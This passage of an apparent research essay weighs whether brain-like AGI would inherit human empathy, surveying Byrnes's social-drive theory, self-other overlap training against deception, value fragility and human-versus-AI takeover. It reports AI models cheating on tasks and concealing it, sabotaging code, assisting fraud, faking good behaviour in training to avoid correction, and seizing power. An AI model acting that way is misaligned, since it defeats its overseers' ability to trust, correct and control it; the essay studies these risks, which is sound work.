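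Evidence from animals has a similar weakness. Rats will refuse to press a lever for food if doing so shocks another rat, and Millidge takes such behaviour across mammals as a sign that empathy comes with their type of brain. But mammals also share a great deal of innate circuitry. *AGI Safety Literature Review* describes a 2017 proposal by Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay, who think that human values depend largely on circuits common to all mammals. If they are right, rats are kind to one another because they inherited those circuits, and a machine with only the learning algorithm would not be kind.

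Millidge thinks psychopaths have weak empathy because their predictors of reward are faulty in general. This is his reply to a serious objection: psychopaths have the same general type of brain as everyone else, so they should have empathy if that type of brain produces it by default. Many also have blunted emotions, poor self-control and trouble learning from punishment, and he points to studies that found an abnormal amygdala.

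The brain-scanning evidence for that explanation is poor, since most studies found no difference in the amygdala. Still, the reply is coherent, and a healthy mammalian brain could tend towards empathy even though psychopaths exist. But anyone hoping for a safe AGI would need every generally intelligent learner of this type to be empathic, and psychopaths show that this is false. If psychopaths' predictors are faulty, a person can have the fault and still hold a job and carry out complicated plans. Engineers could build the same fault into a machine and see no sign of it in the machine's performance.

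Millidge doesn't promise that a machine would be kind either. He expects its empathy to depend on how similarly it represented people and itself. Training on human writing should make those representations more alike, though running in a data centre without a body should make them less so. Empathy is also easy to suppress. He describes a brain-imaging study of Jewish Israeli and Palestinian adolescents, who at first responded to suffering on both sides and then damped their response to the other side's. A machine could learn to suppress its empathy for humans in the same way.

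### Language models and the pull of imitation

Language models, the AI systems we know best, mostly behave much more like people than like Byrnes's ruthless machine. He attributes this to imitation, because in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to produce what people would write. In his February argument, imitation is the explanation for impressive abilities that doesn't also imply ruthlessness, because most of the people being imitated aren't ruthless. He says humans have nothing equivalent. A child who predicts what her mother will say doesn't automatically say it, since hearing words is different from moving the larynx.

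Imitation probably keeps a model's conduct close to the human range, but it doesn't determine where in that range the model falls, because the training text includes the words of nurses, swindlers and concentration camp guards. Companies then train the model further to give it one character, so its position depends heavily on that later training.

Byrnes expects imitation of humans to influence AI less as AI advances. Humanity invented language, science and industry with nobody to copy. He imagines sealing millions of AIs in a box for thousands of years and opening it to find new sciences. The AIs would need some way to choose which new ideas to keep, and he argues that this selection would have to depend on results. Over the centuries, that selection would dilute whatever the AIs had learned from people. He therefore expects ruthless AI by default, either because another kind of AI overtakes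 language models that remain imitators or because somebody makes language models consequentialist enough to keep up.

A commenter replied that people invent things too, and their social instincts restrain them as they do. They suggested that a system that imitated people deeply enough might reproduce both the human way of inventing and the restraint. Byrnes answered that language models can imitate what somebody knows before and after a month of studying mathematics, but not the learning in between, at least not in a way that would carry over to a completely new subject.

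He wrote this in February 2026, and language models have since made major discoveries in mathematics, which is evidence against a low limit on what such systems can invent. The discoveries don't settle the dispute, because the models' developers also use a lot of reinforcement learning. The question is whether a humanlike character formed by imitation survives increasing amounts of training for results. The commenter thought it might, but suspected that developers would probably create ruthless systems by accident unless they were very careful or very lucky.

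Luck in training could also make minds differ even if engineers build them in exactly the same way. Measuring how much would require repeating the same training and changing only the random seed, the number that determines the starting settings and the order of the data. Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen did this in 2020 with a language model called BERT. They trained 100 copies to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test questions, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. On an unfamiliar kind of question, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies that the lawyer visited the doctor, the scores ranged from 0 to 66 per cent.

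BERT was small by present standards, and the task tested grammar rather than values. But the pattern is worrying for anyone who expects to learn a machine's character from familiar tests, because a hundred machines could behave almost identically in every situation their builders had tried and still differ widely in a new one. Repeating the experiment for values would mean training a capable agent many times and testing how each one treats people. That would be extremely expensive for the largest models, so evidence will probably come from small ones first.

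### Evidence that could decide the question

Researchers could test the theories on small brain-like agents before anyone builds an AGI. They could train some with only curiosity and an interest in others, place them in a shared environment, and check whether they ever give up reward to spare another agent harm. Millidge's theory predicts that the agents will show some concern, especially for others that resemble them. Byrnes's predicts that concern will appear briefly early in training, then fade as the agents learn to tell their own rewards from those of others. The environment would have to include encounters in which helping brings no later benefit, so that researchers could distinguish concern from self-interest.

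Researchers could test Jilk and his colleagues' suggestion by removing drives from agents one at a time. If agents without a liking for company never became good at language or planning, builders would have to include some social drives, which would make a mind wholly outside the human range less likely. If such agents learned just as well, Byrnes's default would look more plausible.

Neuroscience could also help. If researchers traced compassion to particular circuits in the hypothalamus or brainstem, and found these circuits weak in callous people who otherwise learned normally, that would support Byrnes's view. If callousness always came with a general fault in learning about reward, that would support Millidge's. For language models, the most useful test would be to measure the same model's behaviour repeatedly as reinforcement learning continued, to see whether its concern for people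 declined.

To learn whether a brain-like AGI would land near the human median or in a tail, researchers would need to train it repeatedly with different seeds and give the resulting machines and large samples of people the same tests of each trait. If the machines clustered around the human average on compassion, honesty and willingness to exploit the weak, human base rates would be a reasonable guide. If their results were scattered, the builders would have to measure the odds of each outcome themselves. Testing would have to start while the agents were still too simple to know they were being tested, because a capable machine with no compassion could give the median human's answers to every question.

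## Choosing the drives instead of copying a typical person

A programmer who knew how to write human drives into a reward function could choose among them instead of copying any one person's exactly. If people differ in character partly because their innate drives differ in strength, as Byrnes believes, she could copy the compassion of the kindest people and leave out the appetite for cruelty. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes observes that some people are helping with the dangers of AI while others are making them worse. He therefore wants a theory of which innate settings produce which kind of adult, and plans to look for one by comparing the research on personality with his own ideas about drives.

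### Four social rewards

The main drives to choose from are the ones Byrnes calls Sympathy, Approval, Schadenfreude and Provocation Reward. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he sorts them by whether the other person feels like a friend or an enemy, and by whether that person is thinking about you at the time.

| Reward | The other person | What feels good | Typical conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | A friend, thinking about something else | The friend's pleasure | Helping, comforting |
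| Approval | A friend, thinking about you | The friend's good opinion of you | Seeking credit, following norms |
| Schadenfreude | An enemy, thinking about something else | The enemy's suffering | Gloating, withholding help |
| Provocation | An enemy, thinking about you | The enemy's annoyance with you | Picking fights |

"Friend" here means anyone who feels as if they are on your side, including a stranger you admire.

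Byrnes traces all four rewards to a hypothetical "compassion / spite circuit" in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he describes in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). First, an innate detector for faces, voices or movement registers a person. For a fraction of a second, attention leaves your own bodily feelings, and a predictor that has learned to recognise your own pleasure and displeasure responds to the other person's apparent feelings instead. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he distinguishes it from ordinary empathy, because it also makes envy and gloating possible. The circuit then issues a reward of roughly

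reward = f × a × p

where p is how pleased (positive) or distressed (negative) the other person seems, f runs from friend (positive) to enemy (negative), and a is arousal, which reflects how much the encounter matters to you.

Byrnes also uses this circuit to answer an objection he raised against Millidge, that a brain would soon learn that other people's pain doesn't hurt it. The predictor learns only while you are attending to your own body, so experience with other people never corrects it. The circuit also produces a real reward, so the concern it creates can last.

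The desire for approval comes from the same circuit, which fires strongly when someone makes eye contact or says hello. That person is usually thinking about you at the time, so you come to want them to be happy *with you*. In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes uses this desire to explain a lot of behavior, including helpfulness, honesty among people who admire honesty, and pride, which he explains as the pleasure of imagining how good you would look to people you admire. The same desire can lead to flattery, hiding mistakes and taking credit for other people's work.

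Byrnes would leave Schadenfreude and Provocation out of an AGI. He argues that it would not need spite to stand up to bullies, because sympathy for the victims and ordinary planning would be enough. The simplest way to remove both rewards would be to make f always positive. His one reservation is that leaving out a major human emotion might damage the empathetic simulation, presumably because the predictor learns to recognise feelings from the AGI's own experience of them. The AGI might therefore need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

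All of this is a hypothesis. Byrnes calls the circuit speculative and "oversimplified at best", and says scientists have not yet identified the neurons that supposedly distinguish friends from enemies.

### An enemy in pain

Suppose Ana finds Tom, who has blocked her promotion for years, at the bottom of the office stairs with a broken ankle. His distress is −3 and her arousal is 2. These invented numbers illustrate how much her behavior depends on the settings.

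| Ana's settings | f | a | Reward from Tom's pain | Likely conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy setting intact | −0.5 | 2 | +3 | Enjoys it and is slow to call for help |
| f always positive | +0.5 | 2 | −3 | Calls an ambulance, or hurries away |
| Very low arousal | −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.15 | Hardly reacts; helps if it is useful to her |
| Sympathy ten times stronger | +5 | 2 | −30 | Stops the pain at once, whatever Tom wants |

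The low-arousal setting reflects Byrnes's tentative theory of the people he calls sociopaths. If arousal multiplies all the social rewards but doesn't affect hunger and most other drives, someone with very little arousal would want food and comfort as much as anyone else but would hardly care how other people felt.

Ana might hurry away because she can end the discomfort that Tom's pain causes her either by relieving his pain or by ignoring it. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes lists several ways people ignore suffering, such as deciding that the sufferer doesn't matter or is really doing fine. He thinks people often resist the temptation to do this because they like to see themselves as compassionate, which is an effect of Approval Reward.

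Ana's desire for approval can also hurt Tom. If colleagues she admires are watching and they value mercy, she will want to help him, but if they all hate him, she may win their approval by stepping over him. The programmers of an AGI could at least choose whose approval it wanted, by having software recognise particular people on video, whereas parents can't choose whom their teenagers admire.

A reader of *Social drives 1* objected that people can feel real compassion for an injured enemy soldier and still oppose his side, which a single switch between friend and enemy doesn't predict. Byrnes answered a similar question by saying that someone can feel like a friend when you notice one thing about them and like an enemy a moment later when you notice another. That may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, since almost any mixture of kindness and hostility would fit it. The soldier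 example does support the idea that people can oppose someone without enjoying their pain. An AGI with f fixed above zero could call an ambulance for Tom and still report him for abusing his position.

### The truth-seeking disagreeable nerd

Leaving out spite would remove one danger, but designers would still have to choose the AGI's character. Byrnes currently favours a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI", which he hopes would be "vaguely in the human distribution of temperament", though far towards the nerdy end. In the scenario he imagines, someone has already built a ruthless brain-like AGI, rivals are at most a year or two behind, and the builders ask him what reward function to write instead. He would want an AGI that reads everything, works out how the world could protect itself from dangerous superintelligence, and discusses the options with people.

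He wants the AGI to be disagreeable because an agreeable one would be a poor adviser. If it wanted people to like its answers, it would tell them what they wanted to hear, and even specialists disagree about which safety plans would work. If it wanted them to be pleased in the long run, it might take over and brainwash them. Wanting to be helpful in the ordinary sense wouldn't solve this either, because few people think it's helpful to keep arguing after the listener has had enough.

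Byrnes describes two ways someone might come to take pride in a trait, using the example of Bob, a proud wine connoisseur. In the "person-first" case, Bob's friends admire connoisseurs, so he becomes one to win their approval. In the "desire-first" case, Bob loves wine, so he finds people who talk about it exciting and comes to admire them. He then enjoys being the sort of person they would admire.

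Byrnes distrusts the person-first route for honesty, because a machine that wants approval will probably learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest. He hopes to use the desire-first route, starting with an innate dislike of confusion and delight in understanding. A machine with these drives would be drawn to people who explain things clearly and come to admire them. Approval Reward would then make it proud of being clear and honest. The safety benefit comes from this pride in telling others the truth. The dislike of confusion isn't enough alone, since any capable schemer also wants to understand its situation.

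A second mechanism may help. Byrnes suspects that thoughts about oneself and thoughts about others interfere with one another, even without any false belief. He describes an eight-year-old who begs an adult to watch him beat a video game, hears that the adult doesn't care, and beams with joy anyway. Byrnes used to explain such behaviour by the boy's mistaken belief that others share his tastes. A clever AGI would soon correct that mistake, and might then lose the pleasure of sharing. Interference that doesn't depend on a false belief would be more likely to last in an intelligent machine. Byrnes is unsure of this explanation and considers the question important to settle.

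He gives several reasons for preferring a human template. People can use their experience of similar characters to anticipate what might go wrong, which they couldn't do with an unprecedented design. The public might also be more comfortable with a familiar type of machine. He attributes his own honesty to a dislike of confusion, and thinks this temperament is unusually common among people doing good work on AI safety. He says that if he had known about algorithms but nothing about people, he would never have invented such a convoluted route to honesty. He is partly optimistic, taking this as a sign that human minds contain other useful ideas, but he also doubts that anything so convoluted would stay stable under new technology and extreme power.

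Byrnes says of this plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", and prefers it only because the alternatives he can think of seem worse. Truth-seeking people with temperaments like his often disagree, so the machine might be sincere and wrong. It might also be right and fail to convince anyone. It might escape and act alone if it cared too much about the future, or neglect the most important problems if it cared too little.

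The weakest step in the argument is from loving understanding to being honest with others. Many curious people lie, and a good con man may be fascinated by how people think. Byrnes's main example is himself, and people are not always right about their own motives. Researchers could at least check whether people who strongly dislike confusion are more honest when lying would benefit them, and whether this still holds when nobody else would find out.

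Disagreeableness is also a risky trait to copy. Byrnes uses the word to mean a willingness to say unwelcome things, but personality questionnaires count both bluntness and lack of compassion as low agreeableness, because the two tend to occur together. Programmers who modelled a machine on disagreeable people could easily make it callous as well as blunt.

### Drives that depend on one another

Designers may not be able to choose each drive independently of the others. Byrnes used to illustrate this with jealousy. A child who is furious that her brother got the bigger slice of cake may grow into an adult who objects when anyone gets less than their share. If the sense of fairness does develop from jealous reactions, an AGI with no jealousy might see nothing wrong with an unjust society.

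The current version of *Two paths forward* says with more confidence that the circuits behind compassion and spite are separable. It says builders could reduce spite, perhaps to zero, and raise compassion, perhaps beyond the human range. It predicts side effects, which may have workarounds, and warns that other good and bad drives could be impossible to separate.

Human variation offers some support for separating kindness from vengefulness. In the games that Peysakhovich and his colleagues studied, how much people cooperated was unrelated to how willing they were to punish. But two traits can vary independently and still rely on the same machinery. A car's top speed may be unrelated to the quality of its headlights, yet both fail if you remove the battery. Studies of ordinary people can't show what would happen if you removed a part that everyone has.

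Norm enforcement may have such a hidden dependence. A reader of *Social drives 2* pointed out that Approval Reward explains why people punish rule-breakers once punishment already wins approval, but not how the practice began. Byrnes suggested that it began with anger. In his example, one sister wants pizza and the other lobbies for sushi. Each makes the other's evening worse, so they start to feel like enemies. Onlookers learn that people get angry about what they care about, and people can then show that they value honesty by getting angry at liars. If he is right, fixing f above zero would remove the original source of norm enforcement. An AGI raised among people could still learn the practice from them, but a society of such AGIs might not reinvent it.

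Byrnes wants to keep both Sympathy and Approval, but in his theory they come from the same circuit. He thinks their relative strength depends on when the circuit fires. He imagines a woman named Phoebe who reacts strongly when people look at her but hardly notices those who don't, and so cares more about being liked than about how others feel. Programmers might therefore have to adjust the balance through the machine's experience as well as its code. Byrnes notes that watching videos of people could produce Sympathy but not Approval, because the people on screen aren't thinking about the viewer. A machine raised mostly on video might care about people's feelings but very little about what they think of it.

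### Compassion beyond the human range

Giving an AGI Sympathy Reward without Approval Reward would be dangerous. Sympathy Reward makes other people's pleasure feel good whether or not they have agreed to whatever produces it. On its own, it would favour slipping antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink. A powerful machine with no other drive to restrain it might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Most people don't want to do such things, and Byrnes credits Approval Reward, which makes us proud to respect others' wishes.

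The restraint works only if the people whose approval matters disapprove. Byrnes lists lobotomies among the acts that sympathy can push people to commit. Much of the medical profession approved of them, and the neurologist who pioneered the operation won a Nobel Prize.

Byrnes's optimistic side argues that a safe strength for Sympathy must exist. If it is extremely weak, it does nothing, and if it is extremely strong, it overrides everything else, so somewhere in between it should be useful without taking over. A simple model shows when this is true. Suppose ordinary help raises someone's pleasure by h and costs the machine effort c, while forced bliss raises it by B and costs the machine A in lost approval and pride. If s is the strength of Sympathy, the machine will help when sh is greater than c and will refrain from force when sB is less than A. A safe setting must therefore satisfy

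c/h < s < A/B

With h and c both at 1, B at 10 and A at 100, any s between 1 and 10 is safe. If better drugs or brain implants raise B to 1,000, the upper limit falls to 0.1 and no setting is safe. A machine that behaves well today could therefore become dangerous as technology improves, even if nobody changes its drives. It would be safer if its pride ruled out force unconditionally, but nobody knows how to guarantee that.

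Byrnes also considers a subtler failure, in which the machine never breaks a norm but slowly shifts people's norms until they accept the bliss it wanted for them. He replies that a machine with foresight would notice what it was doing and disapprove. That disapproval depends on whether its pride extends to the long-term effects of its conduct, which builders would also have to get right.

More sympathy might not produce more help. Byrnes compares distress to litter in a park. People may pick up a single piece, but if somebody has dumped a truckload, they sit somewhere else. A mind that found suffering unbearable could learn to ignore those who suffer. So to push kindness well beyond its human level, as Pope suggests they could, engineers would need to know which kind of concern to strengthen. The kidney donors may be a better model than someone with overwhelming sympathy, since several groups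 of extreme altruists reported less personal distress than other people.

Competition could undo even a good choice of drives. If instructions for building compassion into an AGI were published, a company that wanted a more selfish AGI would know which line of code to delete.

### Berg's search for prosocial algorithms

Cameron Berg, an AI researcher with a background in cognitive science, proposed a broader version of the same project. Many safety plans have a human judge the AI's work, but Berg thought most of us would refuse to give that job to a psychopath. He concluded that when we trust a human judge, we are trusting certain algorithms in that person's brain. He wanted neuroscientists to describe these algorithms mathematically and programmers to build refined versions into the AI, which might then need no human judge.

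Berg recognised that such algorithms could also have bad effects, since a mind that loves its neighbour may hate whoever kills that neighbour. He was encouraged that people can notice and criticise such faults in themselves, and suggested that this ability might be the most valuable algorithm to copy.

Critics replied that trustworthy judges also have decades of experience dealing with other people, which would be hard to reduce to a few formulas. Others doubted that human kindness survives large differences in power, and pointed to how people treat most animals. One of them proposed testing this by training agents with very unequal computing power together and seeing which settings keep the strong ones considerate. That would address the main uncertainty more directly than another study of students sharing small sums of money.

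### Training a model to treat others as itself

Berg later helped test one candidate algorithm. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) started from brain-imaging studies that compared people's responses to their own pain and to other people's. The two responses were more similar in extreme altruists than in most people, and less similar in people with psychopathic traits. The researchers asked whether increasing this self-other overlap in a language model would make it more honest.

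The researchers gave the model pairs of nearly identical sentences. In one, the model plans to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob plans to steal the object and the model has to suggest a room to him. The researchers measured the average squared difference between the model's internal activity in the two cases and adjusted the model to reduce it, without directly rewarding honest answers.

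In the main test, the model and Bob both want to steal an expensive object, and only the model knows which room it is in. Bob asks which room to try. The researchers counted it as deception if the model sent him to the room with the cheap object.

| Model | Deceptive answers before | With a request to be honest | After overlap training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
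| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

The training had little effect on general ability. On a standard test marked out of 10, the two larger models lost about 0.4 points and the smallest lost none. The models could still tell themselves apart from Bob. When a model and Bob had seen the same object in different places, the two smaller models always correctly said where Bob thought it was, and the largest did so 95 per cent of the time.

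The results for new situations were mixed. In a story about a treasure hunt, the two larger models stopped deceiving Bob altogether, but the small one still did so almost every time. Repeating the training with five random seeds produced noticeably different models. Gemma's 9.4 per cent is an average with a standard deviation of 7 points. A workshop version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reports a fall from 95.2 to 15.9 per cent for the same Mistral model, which suggests the starting figure depends a lot on the details of the test.

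These are large effects from about an hour of training, but it is unclear what the models learned. A thief choosing a room for himself would pick the one with the expensive object, so the training may have taught the models mainly to name that room in stories about theft. The treasure hunt results count against this explanation for the larger models but not for the small one. Vaiana responded to criticism of the method by saying the aim was to test whether the training could remove deception in these conditions, not whether it was better than other methods. The experiment supports the limited claim that it could.

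Honesty towards Bob is also different from concern for him. A machine that treated other people's situations as its own might give them what it would want for itself. Byrnes describes the same mistake in people who feel sympathy but don't pay close attention to others. The mistake could be serious for a machine with no body and unusual tastes.

Later work gives two more reasons for caution. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) calls overlap training intuition-driven and notes that it depends on correctly finding where a model represents itself and others. The paper proposes a more principled framework, in which a machine would detect other agents and reconstruct how they choose their actions. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* reports that training mid-sized language models on their own plausible but false reasoning had nearly the same effects on their other behaviour as training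 on true reasoning. The researchers suggest that a general habit of deception may require an agent that keeps private information and succeeds in hiding it over time. If so, overlap training may have changed a language model's answers without changing anything like a liar's character, which a brain-like AGI could well develop.

Byrnes's objection to Millidge also applies here. A brain-like AGI would keep learning after its makers finished training it, so the overlap could disappear unless an innate reward maintained it. Self-other overlap might therefore be a useful addition to Sympathy Reward, but it looks like a poor substitute.

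### Whether editing reduces the uncertainty

Choosing an AGI's drives would make some human character types less likely. If Byrnes is right about the circuit, a machine whose f could never fall below zero should not take pleasure in an enemy's pain. But the further its settings are from those of any real person, the less its builders can learn about it from human base rates.

Suppose that an unedited humanlike mind has a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. An edit that works as intended lowers the chance to 0.1 per cent, but one that backfires, perhaps by removing something that restraint depends on, raises it to 30 per cent. If q is the probability that the edit backfires, the average risk is 0.1 + 29.9q per cent. The edit reduces the risk only if q is below about 3 per cent, so the builders would have to be about 97 per cent sure that it would work as intended. They can't be that sure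 when no one has found the neurons that make up the circuit they would be editing.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to editing, because the builders couldn't really choose an unedited human mind with a known risk. Their copy of the human drives would be incomplete and the AGI's upbringing would be strange, so its risk would be unknown too. If the copy had to be imperfect anyway, it would be foolish to include spite just because people have it.

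Some of the proposed edits depend on more guesswork than others. Leaving out spite seems the most promising, since sympathy and planning could serve most of its useful purposes. The truth-seeking temperament stays closer to characters we know, but whether it would produce honesty depends on a mechanism that Byrnes inferred largely from his own experience. Raising compassion beyond the human range is the least promising at present, because no one has compassion that strong for us to learn from and the likely failure is severe. Until researchers understand the circuits much better, builders who want to use what we know about people should keep each drive at a strength found in some decent person, and in a combination that occurs in real people.

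## What a bad draw would cost

If a parish councillor has strange or selfish values, other people can outvote him, sue him or move away. Nobody could do any of this to a brain-like AGI with enough power to decide the long-term future, so differences in values that hardly matter among neighbours might matter enormously in the AGI. The standard example of a mind far outside the human range is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns all the matter it can reach into paperclips because making them is its only goal. Almost everyone would rather have a decent person in charge than that machine, but it is less obvious whether a callous or cruel person would be better.

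### When small differences become large

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), asks whether ordinary people might be paperclip maximisers from one another's point of view. He starts from Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile, meaning that a future could lose all its worth if the mind shaping it lacked just one human value. A mind indifferent to boredom might replay a single perfect experience for ever. One that didn't care about contact with reality might put everyone in machines that feed them pleasant illusions.

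The general argument concerns an agent whose goals are slightly wrong. Among the options people normally face, those that score well by the agent's standard usually score well by the right one too. A very powerful agent searches a vastly larger set of options for the highest score, and at that extreme the two standards may no longer agree. The future it prefers would then be no better than a random one by the right standard, and a random arrangement of matter has no value. Researchers call this problem extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good guide once someone aims for it.

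Carlsmith points out that this argument isn't specific to AI and sets no threshold below which a difference in values would be harmless. Some of his friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss or a life of illusions. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians mainly want as little suffering as possible. The two groups agree about most practical matters, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would empty it. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to railway lines that share a track through the city and end in opposite suburbs.

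Thinking harder about one's values might not help. Nate Soares of MIRI expects the first AIs to have a tangle of conflicting motives, and to sort them out in ways that depend on accidents of where they started. Failed predictions help correct false beliefs, but goals aren't corrected in the same way. Carlsmith replies that people also have tangled motives, and that how they sort them out depends on accidents too. Much of what people want is also for themselves and their families, so two complete egoists would want incompatible futures even if they agreed about every fact.

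Anyone who accepted all these premises could not trust anyone else with unlimited power, or even their own future self, since a book or a love affair might change their values slightly before they took control. Carlsmith doesn't hold this view. He wants people who use the premises against AI to notice what they imply about humans.

### Ways out

One way to avoid this problem is if people would share nearly the same values after reflecting for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Another is if selfish desires saturate. Someone who already owns a thousand mansions may have little use for more, so she might use most of the universe to benefit other people, even if she cares about them less than herself. Carlsmith asks whether an AI's desires could be made to saturate too. That presumably depends on the drive, since a meal satisfies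 hunger but a reward for a growing bank balance has no natural stopping point.

The premise may be wrong. Katja Grace, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith cites, observes that faces could be called fragile, because a face without a nose looks nothing like a normal one. Programs that learn to generate faces still almost never leave out the nose. So although trained systems make mistakes, they may seldom make the kind that would ruin everything.

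Suppose two people's ratings of possible futures follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5. The future that one of them likes best out of a million will be about 4.9 standard deviations above average by her ratings and about 2.4 above average by the other person's. Harder optimisation would then help both of them. The argument for a worthless future therefore depends on the correlation disappearing among the extreme options. That might happen, but Carlsmith says someone would have to explain when and why.

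Readers of the essay suggested another solution. If a ruler wants her subjects to have what *they* want, then pursuing her values harder will also serve theirs, even if her own tastes are peculiar. This seems the most promising answer, but it depends on how much the ruler cares about what others want, which varies greatly among people. A kind ruler might produce an excellent world despite her odd tastes, but a callous one would have little reason to share it, even if her tastes were conventional.

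Carlsmith thinks a great many people would do far better than a paperclip maximiser, both at keeping everyone alive and at making the future a good place to live, but he doesn't say that all people would.

### A person or an AI in charge

*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, compares two disasters, an AI seizing control of the world and a person doing so with the help of AI. Davidson expects AIs to be nicer than people on average, because evolution rewarded selfishness whenever people could get away with it, while developers can watch an AI constantly and try to reward only good behaviour.

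But the average person and the average AI don't seize power, so we have to compare the people and AIs that do. At first this seems to favour the human, because we know roughly how human values vary, and most people want familiar things such as friendship, pleasure and games. We know much less about the values of future AIs, so the worst of them could be much worse than the average.

This could reverse the ranking, as in the following example with invented numbers. Suppose people's values average 0 on a moral scale where higher is better, with a standard deviation of 1, and AIs' values average 1 with a standard deviation of 3. If every mind below −2 seizes power and no others do, the people who seize it will average about −2.4 and the AIs about −3.6, even though AIs as a whole have the better average.

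Davidson, however, thinks a takeover would be only moderate evidence that an AI had bad goals, because its decision to take over would depend more on whether it respected laws and human control than on how good its ultimate goals were. If willingness to seize power in the same example has a correlation of just 0.3 with bad values, and the same shares of people and AIs seize it as before, the values of those who seize it average about −0.7 for people and −0.4 for AIs. The AIs' values are then better on average, as they were before selection.

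Davidson expects the connection to be stronger for people. He thinks those who seize power are likely to be self-obsessed and ruthless, and that people vary enough for this selection to pick out some terrible characters. They may also want revenge or enjoy cruelty, which he considers less likely in an AI. But a ruler who already has everything has less practical reason to mistreat anybody. Davidson also thinks an AI able to take over would make fewer catastrophic blunders, though a human ruler could avoid many of them by following an AI's advice. On balance, he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

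A brain-like AGI could combine the special danger of a human ruler with the unpredictability of an artificial one. A copy of the human social instincts might give it spite and a taste for revenge. Its builders would also face much of the uncertainty that Davidson associates with AI, because its drives would be incomplete and its upbringing strange.

Some readers objected that an AI clever enough to take over would behave well in training whatever its goals, because good behaviour earned rewards and avoided correction, so we could infer almost nothing about its goals from that behaviour. Others said the outcome depends on how hard it is to give an AI good values. If it is easy, an AI that seizes power might still be fairly benevolent, but if it is hard, its goals could be almost anything.

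Another objection is that hardly any competent human wants everyone dead. Once people have food and safety, most of what they still want involves other people, whether love, admiration or submission, so even a tyrant needs subjects. A defender of Davidson's view replied that absolute power might remove this protection, because a ruler could replace human company with AI companions that were funnier, more attractive and more obedient. Historical conquerors spared people partly because they needed workers and soldiers.

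Readers also thought a human tyranny would be easier to recover from, since tyrants change their minds and eventually die. But a tyrant with a superintelligent AI might stop ageing and make the regime permanent. This reply is strong because most reasons for preferring a bad human to a bad machine depend on human limitations, which advanced technology could remove. A brain-like AGI would lack many of those limitations from the start.

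### How nice current models are

Davidson's expectation rests partly on his impression that today's AIs are humble, cooperative and kind. Results from games partly support this impression. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared language models with people in several games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. People cooperate in about 20 to 50 per cent of rounds. Every model either cooperated far more than that or never cooperated.

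The models also behaved unlike people over time. In repeated public goods games, people usually contribute less as the rounds go by. Only one of eleven models did this, and seven contributed more at the end than at the start. Letting players punish one another raises contributions among people, but it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models where the comparison was possible. Most of these models look generous, but we couldn't predict the ways they are generous from human base rates.

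The generosity also depends on the role someone assigns the model. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model gave away 49.1 per cent in a dictator game when told to act as a generous person and 22.1 per cent when told to act as a selfish one. The selfish version gave only about six percentage points less than the human average of 28 per cent. But a model has no use for money, so it loses nothing by giving it away. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) tested 24 models and found a marked gap between their self-reported altruism and their choices.

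Models look less virtuous when they have difficult work to finish. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which models working as independent agents sabotaged code and assisted fraud.

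Models vary greatly in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests for cheating in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives Gray Swan's figures for other models, including 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

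Some of this behaviour may come from the training that Davidson hoped would make AIs good. OpenAI warns that a model may learn to pursue whatever its grader rewards instead of what its designers intended, and that its behaviour will look the same either way as long as the grader is right. The Decoder describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also began considering harmful goals and cooperating with imaginary criminals. After a series of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe.

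Davidson's premise therefore holds much better for ordinary conversation than for tasks where cheating is rewarded. He anticipated part of this problem, since he expected future models to train more on tasks that reward results and thought this might produce drives of little value to people. Cheating on a task is also evidence of disregard for rules rather than malice. We can infer little from any of this about a brain-like AGI, because much of a language model's good manners probably comes from imitating human text.

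### Indifference and malice

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, consider people with high levels of four related traits: manipulativeness, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They think Hitler, Stalin and Mao had these traits. Hitler, for example, ordered that the executions of men who had plotted against him be filmed, and his minister Albert Speer said he watched the film repeatedly. In the worst case they describe, such a person controls an obedient AGI and can live forever, so nobody would be left to restrain his cruelty.

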